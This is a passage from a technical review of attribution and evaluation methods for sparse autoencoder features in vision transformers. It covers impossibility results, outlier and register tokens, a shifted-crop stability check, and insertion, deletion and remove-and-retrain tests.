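On the transformer, the averaging in the first line creates a different problem by hiding differences in how much each token contributes. Suppose there are four tokens. Tokens 1 and 4 contain the relevant content, with value 1, and the other two are empty. The class token gives token 1 an attention weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Token 1 then contributes seven times as much as token 4, but Grad-FAM averages the four gradients to 0.25 and shows the two as equally bright.

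Flovik supports the maps with examples. In a photograph of a church and a golf ball, the map of the dominant feature covers the church and another feature's map covers the ball. Suppressing the church feature changes the model's answer from "church" to "golf ball". This is good evidence that the feature matters to the answer, but it doesn't test the map, which could still be wrong about the pixels.

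### What an attribution map leaves open

"Despair" seems to need both pills and a frowning face. An attribution map is poorly suited to showing this. Consider three features that depend on two patches, a and b, which both have the value 1 in the photograph and 0 when blank:

| Feature | Photograph | a reduced to 0.9 | a blanked | Integrated gradients for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
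| Adds them up: 0.25a + 0.25b | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Needs either: min(0.5, 0.5a + 0.5b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The three maps are identical, although blanking patch a removes the first feature, halves the second and leaves the third unchanged. The plain gradient differs between the features. At each patch, it is 1 for the first, 0.25 for the second and 0 for the third. But the zeros make it look as if neither patch matters to the third feature, when blanking both would remove it.

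*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP methods, including KernelSHAP, have both properties.

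Imagine using the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an image, for instance that a certain pixel has no effect or that it has some effect. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the effect when there is one, and specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none, both for the least favourable model. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that for any rule based on a complete and linear method,

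specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the image and then bends the function further away, towards the baseline, until the score takes any desired value. This requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which neural networks generally are. A sparse feature's activation is also the output of a flexible network, so there is little reason to expect it to escape.

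The theorem is about guarantees over a whole class of models. Integrated gradients could still be informative for one trained CLIP encoder, and the insertion results of Han and colleagues suggest that it is. The theorem also doesn't cover AttnLRP or Grad-FAM, because they don't use a baseline, but that isn't evidence that they are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with small convolutional networks on three image datasets. All five methods they tried, including the plain gradient, predicted the effect of changing a pixel about as well as guessing. These results count less against patch-level maps, because changing a single pixel hardly affects most predictions, whereas a patch in ViT-L/14 contains 196 pixels. On simpler tabular data, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

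*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring patches usually are. The proof relies on different models fitting the data equally well, so it matters less to someone auditing one fixed encoder.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model many times. In their example, ten pixels of an X-ray contain a watermark, and they ask whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works for a question about one region but not for a complete map. An auditor who suspects that a feature responds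 to a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray should change the label and measure the feature.

### Feature gradients in class maps

Attribution can also use sparse features to help explain the model's answer. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses them to correct TransMM, which weights a transformer's attention maps by gradients of the class score and combines them across layers. For each patch token, the correction multiplies every feature's activation f_k by the gradient of the class score along that feature's direction d_k, then adds up the products. It increases the weight of patches with unusually high totals in TransMM's map and decreases the weight of those with unusually low totals.

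Šula tested the maps by replacing patches with the image's average value and comparing the change in the class score with the map's scores. The two measures below make this comparison in different ways, and higher is better for both. As a control, Šula shuffled the feature directions so that each activation was paired with the wrong direction.

| Images | Measure | TransMM | With sparse features | With shuffled directions |
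|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

A third measure, Pixel Flipping, improved by 10.8% on the X-rays, 3.5% on ImageNet and 1.8% on the endoscopy images, though the endoscopy gain wasn't statistically significant. The shuffled control did worse in every comparison. Šula concludes that the improvement depends on the meaning of the features.

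The arithmetic makes that conclusion doubtful. If g is the gradient at a token, the total for that token is

Σ_k f_k (d_k · g) = g · Σ_k f_k d_k = g · (ĥ − b)

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the token and b is its constant offset. Once the products are added up, the individual features drop out. What remains is the gradient multiplied by a close copy of the token, since most of these SAEs explained more than 90% of the variance. Almost the same correction should be possible without an SAE. Shuffling the directions replaces the copy with an unrelated vector, so the control shows that the token's content matters and not that its division into features does. A better control would multiply the gradient by the original token, less the same offset.

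The correction also assumes that a token describes the patch beneath it. For the two medical encoders, the correction worked best in layers 3 to 7. Šula, citing Han and colleagues, suggests that tokens in later layers may mix in too much information from elsewhere in the image. That is plausible, but with the CLIP encoder on ImageNet, the best single layer by SaCo was layer 9 of 12.

Some individual cases went wrong. A feature for animal fur raised the weight of fur in pictures of some dog breeds but lowered it on a giant panda. A feature for feathers and animal skin lowered the weight of patches in 96% of cases and sometimes erased the body of a vulture or an eagle from the map.

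### Editing the tokens that attribution selects

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) follow attribution with a change to the model's activations. They start from a feature of the class token and compute its gradient with respect to the patch tokens one layer earlier. They keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the gradient's total size, and express the gradient there in terms of a few active patch features. They then shift the selected tokens in that direction, run the final layer and check whether the class-token feature responds. A separate decoder turns the edited tokens back into an image so that a person can see what changed.

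If the feature responds, the selected tokens can influence it, whereas a gradient alone only predicts that they can. But these tokens come from the second-to-last layer, where each one may already contain information from other patches, so the experiment traces the feature back one layer and not to the pixels.

Gu and colleagues also show that two features can be active on nearly the same regions but differ in meaning. For example, one may track whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Their edited images helped a little to tell such features apart. They asked a language model to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, adding the edited images to the top images raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%.

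This benchmark's set of 1,000 features excludes any with more than 20% of their activation on the background. The filter is reasonable for a study of plumage and car parts, but it removes Elsewhere features and probably features like "Despair" too. An auditor searching for shortcuts will be interested in those background features, and neither the activation map nor this benchmark can replace testing them by changing the pixels.

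## Tokens that carry whole-image information

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens lose much of the detail of their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. These tokens usually come from patches of sky, wall or floor, so a feature sometimes fires on an empty background.

### Outlier tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens after DINOv2 proved worse than its predecessor, DINO, at locating objects without labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm (the length of the vector) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outlier tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. The image patches at their positions looked much like neighbouring patches, so the model lost little by discarding the local information.

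To find out what the outliers contain, they trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models identified a token's position in the grid correctly 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for classifying the whole image. Using one random token from each aircraft photograph, a classifier identified the type of aircraft 17.1% of the time from ordinary tokens and 79.1% from outliers, close to the 87.3% for the class token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 65.8% from ordinary tokens and 69.0% from outliers.

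Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches as working memory. To fix this, they trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch and that users discard at the output. The outliers disappeared from the image, and object discovery on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

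*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traces the outliers to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the small network that processes each token separately in layer 6, and fewer than ten of that network's neurons are consistently very active at outlier positions. When Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation of each such neuron to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the outliers moved to that patch. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

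The researchers then moved the outliers out of the image and into a blank token added when the model runs. This "test-time register" needs no retraining, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they silenced the neurons instead of moving their activity, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The model therefore needs the outliers, but not in any particular place, so the specific patch of sky a feature picks out shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

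Another of their experiments confirms that an outlier token loses the content of its patch. Writing a misleading word across an object fooled CLIP in 50.5% of cases. Moving outliers onto the word cut that rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the word (7.6%).

### Large norms and misleading backgrounds are separate problems

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiments on more models and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. Small models such as OpenCLIP-B also had outliers, though DINOv2-S had none, so size alone doesn't explain them. In DINOv2-L, some tokens attracted extreme attention from the class token without having a large norm, so a norm map and an attention map can mark different tokens as unusual.

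Their evidence that outliers lose local information is more mixed than their summary suggests. In OpenCLIP-B, outliers were clearly worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels and better for classifying the image (69.5% against 59.2%). But predictions of exact grid position were correct slightly more often for outliers than for ordinary tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although the wrong predictions were further off. The results were different again for transformers that process images at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT-b2, position predictions from outliers were always correct, and outliers were worse for classification. Claims about outliers in one encoder therefore need checking before they are applied to another.

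Registers also don't fix everything that makes a background patch misleading. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the token for the whole image, and counted how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's box:

| Model | Large norms | Highest score inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on labels | yes | 42.7% |
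| The same with registers | no | 41.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | yes | 39.8% |
| The same with registers | no | 37.6% |
| OpenCLIP convolutional network | no | 53.9% |

Registers removed the large norms, but the highest scores stayed on the background as often as before. This is less surprising given that cosine similarity ignores vector length. The result still means that a token of ordinary length can hold information from elsewhere in the image.

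Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to "lazy aggregation". A single label per image doesn't specify where the object is, and global attention lets the model spread information about it over the many background tokens. Masking the highest-scoring half of the input patches didn't reduce accuracy, which fits this account, since the pixels there contributed little. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised the share of peaks inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. This result supports a role for global attention, although a model that classifies so much worse may differ in other ways too.

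*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about what outliers hold. The researchers trained separate SAEs on register tokens and on the tokens with the largest norms, and found that features of the high-norm tokens mostly described texture and background. But they used DINOv2-small and defined outliers as the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a rule that selects tokens even in a model without outliers. Removing the five strongest features from the selected tokens changed the model's final representation by only 0.31%, which also suggests that these were mostly ordinary background tokens.

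### What outliers do to a dictionary

Outliers can distort an SAE's training and quality scores as well as its heatmaps. Suppose that 2% of tokens have vectors ten times as long as the rest. Squared error grows with the square of the length, so in every 100 tokens, the 2 outliers contribute 200 units of squared length and the 98 ordinary tokens contribute 98. An SAE that reconstructs the outliers perfectly but misses 20% of the squared length of every ordinary token would have an overall error of 19.6/298, or about 7%. Anyone interpreting features on ordinary patches should therefore compute the error on those patches alone.

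*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) documents a related effect in language models, where unusually large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The features that looked most important were also the least reproducible. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, because each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. Adding a penalty on the size of activations raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. How far these results apply to image encoders is uncertain, but they add to the case for retraining an SAE before trusting a feature that fires on outliers.

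Evidence is mixed on whether outliers matter to the language model in a chat-style VLM. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that an outlier from the vision encoder received 1.13% of the attention from an answer's words, against 0.15% for an ordinary image token. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely ignored such tokens and focused on others. The results may differ because the models do. In the LLaVA model that Jiang and colleagues examined, the outliers showed up in the language model's attention. Yet when Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers into a register that the language model never received, the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. High attention to an outlier is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on it.

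### Shifting the crop by one patch

If the location of whole-image information is arbitrary, a small change of framing might move it. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses this idea to test individual sparse features. The method is to enlarge a photograph until it is one patch wider and taller than the encoder's input, then cut out two crops, one starting at the top left corner and the other one patch right and one patch down. For CLIP-L/14, whose grid is 16 × 16, the crops share 15 × 15 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the position of each shared patch and in the strip of other patches along the edges.

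Two maps of the shared patches are compared using the earth mover's distance (EMD). Each map is scaled to a total weight of one. The EMD is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving weight between patches, where work is the weight moved times the distance in patches.

They began with the attention that the class token pays to patches in the last layer, and split it into attention on outliers and on all other tokens. Averaged over 1,000 images and all attention heads, the results were:

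| Encoder | EMD, outliers | EMD, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 5.39 | 2.50 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.41 | 1.33 |
| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | 5.18 | 1.49 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.18 | 3.75 |
| DINOv2 | 6.96 | 0.61 |

Part of this gap may come from the small number of outliers. If an image has four equally attended outliers and one changes position, a quarter of the outlier attention moves with it. The remaining attention is spread over more than 200 tokens, so no single token matters much. A comparison with an equally small set of strongly attended ordinary tokens would be fairer. Still, Ro and colleagues' maps of token norms leave little doubt that outliers change position between crops.

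For a sparse feature, they take the five images that activate it most, make both crops of each, and compute the contextual dependency score (CDS):

CDS = average of EMD(M₁, M₂) / D

M₁ and M₂ are the feature's activation maps on the shared patches, each scaled to sum to one. D is the diagonal of the shared grid, which is 15√2 ≈ 21.2 patches for CLIP-L/14. If a feature fires on one patch and that activation moves three patches across and four down, the EMD is 5 and the image's score is 0.24. If half of the activation stays in place, the score is 0.12.

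Most features scored low, with separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set a cut-off between them for each encoder, at 0.14 for CLIP-B/16, 0.20 for CLIP-L/14 and 0.13 for CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels. This classed 29%, 15% and 32% of the dictionary features, respectively, as high-scoring. These shares depend on the cut-offs, and they measure something different from the 14% that Han and colleagues flagged by comparing activation with attribution. The high-scoring features in CLIP-L/14 track the outliers, with an activation of 172 on outliers and 2.7 on other tokens.

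Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear models on what remained. Segmentation is scored by mIoU, the IoU averaged across classes:

| Encoder | Task | Original | Without high-scoring features | Without low-scoring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Segmentation, mIoU | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
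| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | Segmentation, mIoU | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |
| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | ImageNet accuracy | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

They take the fall in segmentation as evidence that low-scoring features carry local information. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because low-scoring features account for about 95% of the activation on ordinary tokens in CLIP-B/16, so subtracting them removes most of what the SAE captured there. Removing a random set of features with the same total activation would show how much of the fall is specific to low-scoring features.

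The 336-pixel model is an exception to the division between the groups. Removing its low-scoring features improved classification, and those features were more active on outliers than on other tokens (89 against 51). Many of its background patches also had raised norms. Ro and colleagues suggest that this model has low-scoring features for plain backgrounds and that its outliers share those features. A low-scoring feature in this model may therefore still respond to outliers.

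The score also measures stability, which isn't quite the same as how widely a feature gathers its evidence. An "Elsewhere" feature whose evidence is a rabbit, but which fires steadily on the surrounding grass, could score low because it fires on the grass in both crops. Both maps sum to one, so a feature whose map keeps its shape but loses 90% of its strength scores zero.

### When the map moves and the answer doesn't

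Saliency maps have a similar-looking problem. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted a constant from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. Every later value in the network, including the predictions, stayed the same, but several kinds of saliency map changed.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with x₁ = 1 for the object and x₂ = 0 for the background, and the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The score is 2, and gradient-times-input gives (2, 0), which highlights the object. If we subtract 1 from both pixels and add 4 to the score to compensate, the pixels are 0 and −1 and the score is still 2. But gradient-times-input now gives (0, −2), which highlights the background. The plain gradient is (2, 2) in both cases. In this example, integrated gradients changes if its baseline is always zero, but not if the baseline is the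 darkest value in the data, since that value shifts with the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues also chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to the image itself that were too small to see and kept the predicted label but altered the saliency map. They found such changes for several saliency methods. They attribute this to the many bends in a deep network's output surface, where a tiny step across a bend can turn the gradient in a new direction while the label stays the same. The new map may show the new gradient correctly, but it is a mistake to treat the gradient at a single point as the reason for the answer.

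An activation map passes Kindermans and colleagues' test because it depends only on the tokens, which the compensated shift leaves unchanged. The shifted-crop test does change the tokens. If the feature was active over one piece of wall in the first crop and over another in the second, the two maps should differ. The map is faithful to the encoder, but it is a mistake to assume that the encoder stores information about a thing at that thing's location in the image. Averaging the maps over many crops would give a steadier picture, but it would hide the instability that the viewer needs to know about.

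Attribution maps of sparse features can inherit the known problems of saliency maps. They also have a new problem if they start from the feature's strongest token, because that token may differ between crops. But this variation can be useful. If the activation peak moves around the background while the attribution map keeps highlighting the same pills or rabbit, the attribution map is the better guide to the evidence.

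### A check before reading a map

The shifted-crop test needs no labels and only two runs of the encoder per image, so anyone with access to the encoder and the SAE can apply it to a single feature:

1. Choose several images in which the feature is strongly active and the object lies well inside the frame. For an encoder with a 224-pixel input and 14-pixel patches, resize each to 238 × 238 pixels.
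2. Cut out two 224-pixel crops, one from the top left corner and one starting 14 pixels further right and down. Feed them in without any further resizing or cropping.
3. Match row r, column c of the second map with row r + 1, column c + 1 of the first. Compare the raw activations on one colour scale, along with their totals and the EMD.
4. Plot the token norms for both crops at the layer where the SAE is attached.
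5. Compare the model's answers to the two crops.

The choice of layer matters in step 4 because Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no outliers in the output of DINOv2-B, whereas Ro and colleagues found them in its second-to-last layer. Step 5 is included because the model itself may be sensitive to framing, and if its answer changes along with the map, the two maps describe different decisions. In a comparison of several architectures, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) found that a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under the worst small shift of the crop.

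| Activation on the shared patches | Norms at the peak | How to read the map |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in place | Ordinary | The location is stable, but the evidence may still lie elsewhere |
| Stays in place | Very large | The token may hold whole-image information, so don't name the feature after the patch |
| Moves | Very large | The feature probably follows outliers, and its location means little |
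| Moves | Ordinary | The feature depends on position or context, so trace its evidence |

There is no universal cut-off for "moves", so running a few other features on the same crops gives a useful comparison. If the encoder merges patches before the SAE, the shift must equal a whole merged block. The check is also necessary for an encoder with registers, given what Shi and colleagues found.

When a feature seems to follow outliers, an auditor can use the method of Jiang and colleagues to move the outliers to another patch without changing the image, then check whether the feature's peak moves with them. Some encoders may need more work. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that outliers are much more severe in SigLIP2, and that a single round of test-time registers sometimes left a second set behind.

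## Testing maps by removing or editing parts of the image

If an attribution map is right, changing the patches it ranks highest should most change the value being explained. Insertion and deletion tests check this by rerunning the model on altered images. Researchers developed these tests for saliency maps, where the value is a class score, but it can also be a sparse feature's activation.

### From a ranking to a score

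The basic procedure comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the heatmap's values. They filled the top square with random colours, recorded the class score, moved on to the next square and stopped after 100, which covered 15.7% of the image. If f(x_k) is the score after k squares and L is the total number of squares replaced, the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

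AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [f(x_0) − f(x_k)], summed over k from 0 to L and averaged over images

A map does well if the score drops early as squares of the image are replaced. The researchers also replaced squares in random order as a baseline. On one collection of scene photographs, plain gradient maps did worse than the random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the researchers had helped to invent, did best on all three collections.

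Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this procedure into a pair of tests. The insertion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by the map's values.
2. Start from a blurred or blank image and record the score.
3. Restore the content of the highest-ranked pixels, then the next, recording the score each time.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of the image restored, and compute the area under the curve.

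The deletion test starts from the intact photograph and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. A good map has a large area under the curve for insertion and a small one for deletion. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, maps from RISE scored 0.73 for insertion and 0.11 for deletion, compared with 0.68 and 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

The four-patch example shows how to read such areas. Only patch 1 drives the feature, although the feature fires at token 4. With the activation divided by its value on the full image, the insertion curve depends only on when patch 1 appears:

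| Patch 1 is inserted | Activation after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| second | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| third | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |
| last | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |

A correct attribution map ranks patch 1 first and gets an area of 0.875. The activation map ranks patch 4 first and leaves the other three tied at zero. If the tester breaks the ties at random, patch 1 is equally likely to come second, third or last, and the area averages 0.375. A completely random order averages 0.5, so the activation map does worse than guessing here because it ranks an empty patch first.

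Areas are comparable between different rankings for the same feature, but not between features. In the earlier comparison of three features that depend on patches a and b, integrated gradients gave all three the same map. Suppose the image also has two irrelevant patches, and the ranking correctly puts a and b first:

| Feature | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both a and b | 0.625 | 0.125 |
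| Adds a and b up | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Needs either a or b | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The ranking is perfect in every row, yet the scores differ, so running both tests gives information that the attribution map lacks. A feature that needs both patches recovers late but disappears quickly, while a feature that needs only one of them recovers at once and survives the first deletion.

### Blanked images and retraining

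A classifier isn't trained on half-blank photographs, so its score may fall because the image looks strange and not because evidence is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the score can also rise misleadingly, since a classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon. They start the insertion test from a blurred photograph because this puts fewer sharp edges around the restored region. They fill deleted regions with a constant colour because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

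Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the damaged ones right. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so about five sixths of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar and the rest from lost information.

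Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), accounts for this. For each saliency method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the map ranked highest. They then trained five networks from scratch on each damaged dataset. If a method finds the informative pixels, these networks should be inaccurate.

With retraining, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on any of three datasets, and no better than an edge detector. The same methods had seemed to work without retraining. Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image didn't help, but averaging the squares of those maps or taking their variance did far better than random.

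Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises ducks by the water around them, so a faithful map ranks the water first. Once the water is removed, a retrained network can learn to use the ducks' feet instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would score the map poorly even though it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one that produced the maps, and that redundant information can hide a pixel's importance. They test several levels of removal partly to find the point at which no redundant copy is left.

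ROAR has no direct counterpart for a sparse feature. A retrained encoder produces different tokens, and an SAE trained on those tokens has a new dictionary, which may not contain the feature. Li found that even with a fixed encoder, many matched features from separately trained SAEs had different effects. Anyone testing a feature's map therefore has to keep the original encoder and SAE and deal with unfamiliar images without retraining.

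### What the shape of a mask gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that retraining introduces another problem. For example, a network might have to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map covers the object, so removing the map's top pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can classify the picture by the hole's position. Its accuracy then stays high, so the test gives a correct map a bad score.

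To find out how much the holes reveal in practice, they trained a network on masks alone. Each mask showed which pixels a saliency method would remove from a photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but none of the photograph's colours. For one method, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

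They explain the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term cancels the second if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. It is zero if the mask is obvious, for example when every missing pixel has the same colour.

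Rong and colleagues therefore looked for a fill that was harder to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour, and added a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels were also missing, they solved for all the missing values together.

The new fill made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour, eight saliency methods were ranked once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, whereas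 ROAR took 65 minutes.

Both tests still favor compact masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed attribution maps before scoring them. Smoothing uses neither the model nor the photograph, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet it improved the average score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the test and the type of smoothing.

The likely reason is that a missing pixel matters less when its neighbours are still there. A ROAR test on photographs of birds used two random masks that contained no information about the model. Removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained network 71% accurate, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

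This casts some doubt on ROAR's original ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful approaches seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Song and colleagues found that differences in how scattered the masks were accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This relationship alone doesn't discredit the ranking, since a better method might also produce more compact maps, but the smoothing experiment shows that compactness can raise a score by itself.

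For sparse features, this bias matters when someone compares a ragged attribution map with a smoother one. It is probably weaker on a patch grid, because each patch is a block of 196 or 256 pixels. It shouldn't disappear, though, since an object is easier to recognise when it loses scattered patches than when it loses the same number of adjacent ones.

### When the tests disagree

An auditor usually has one map of one image, whereas most of these benchmarks average over thousands. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether the scores are reliable for individual maps, using checks from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods, and measured how well the raters agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

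α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image ranks the methods in the same order, and 0 means the orders are random. The paper also checked whether different metrics agreed about the same maps.

Tomsett and colleagues tested the metrics on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they could be unreliable on both counts. Results also depended on details that papers often leave unexplained, such as whether the fill was the average colour or random colours. The team concluded that the metrics weren't measuring the same property. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its map of a particular X-ray is right.

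*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that the choice of fill changed both RISE's maps and the removal-test scores, and recommends against using such methods in practice. That recommendation seems too strong, because a ranking that holds under several fills is still informative, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on a single fill.

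A map can also have an unfair advantage if the procedure that made it is similar to the one used to test it. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces a method that makes maps by perturbing the image, and reports that this method beat all its competitors on the insertion test. The paper describes this result as expected, because the insertion test perturbs the image in a comparable way. A map made by masking patches with grey should therefore also be tested with a different fill.

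### Running the tests on a sparse feature

The tests work for any number that a model computes from an image. *Why do These Match?* (2019) applied insertion and deletion to a score for how similar two images are, rescaled from 0 to 1 for each pair. Han and colleagues applied insertion to sparse features and showed that attribution maps recover a feature's activation faster than activation maps do.

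Which claim the test can support depends on which number is recorded. Recording the feature's activation tests the evidence claim. Recording the model's answer tests only whether the patches matter to the answer. If removing the blue jay's wing changes the answer, the model may have relied on the wing's shape or on any of the hundreds of other features active there. Testing the use claim therefore requires changing the feature itself inside the model.

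A feature has an activation at every token, so the tester must also choose whether to measure the activation at the original peak, the highest activation anywhere or the total. If the feature follows outlier tokens, blanking a patch may move the outliers. The activation at the old peak would then disappear even if the feature were just as active elsewhere. One run of the encoder gives all three numbers, so it makes sense to record them all.

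If an SAE keeps only the K largest entries, editing the image can set a feature to zero by raising another entry above it. Suppose K is 2 and a token's three largest entries are 5, 4 and 3, where 4 belongs to the feature under test. If a grey fill raises the 3 to 6, the SAE keeps the 6 and the 5, and the tested feature drops to zero although its value before selection is still 4. Recording values before the selection step avoids mistaking this drop for lost evidence.

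Choosing what to fill the removed area with is harder. A fill can activate a feature directly, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries may include features for blank areas, blur or straight edges. Large plain areas may also affect outlier tokens, which Darcet and colleagues found mostly at patches that resembled their neighbours. Rong and colleagues fill by averaging neighbouring pixels, which is less conspicuous but produces something close to a blur when a whole patch is missing.

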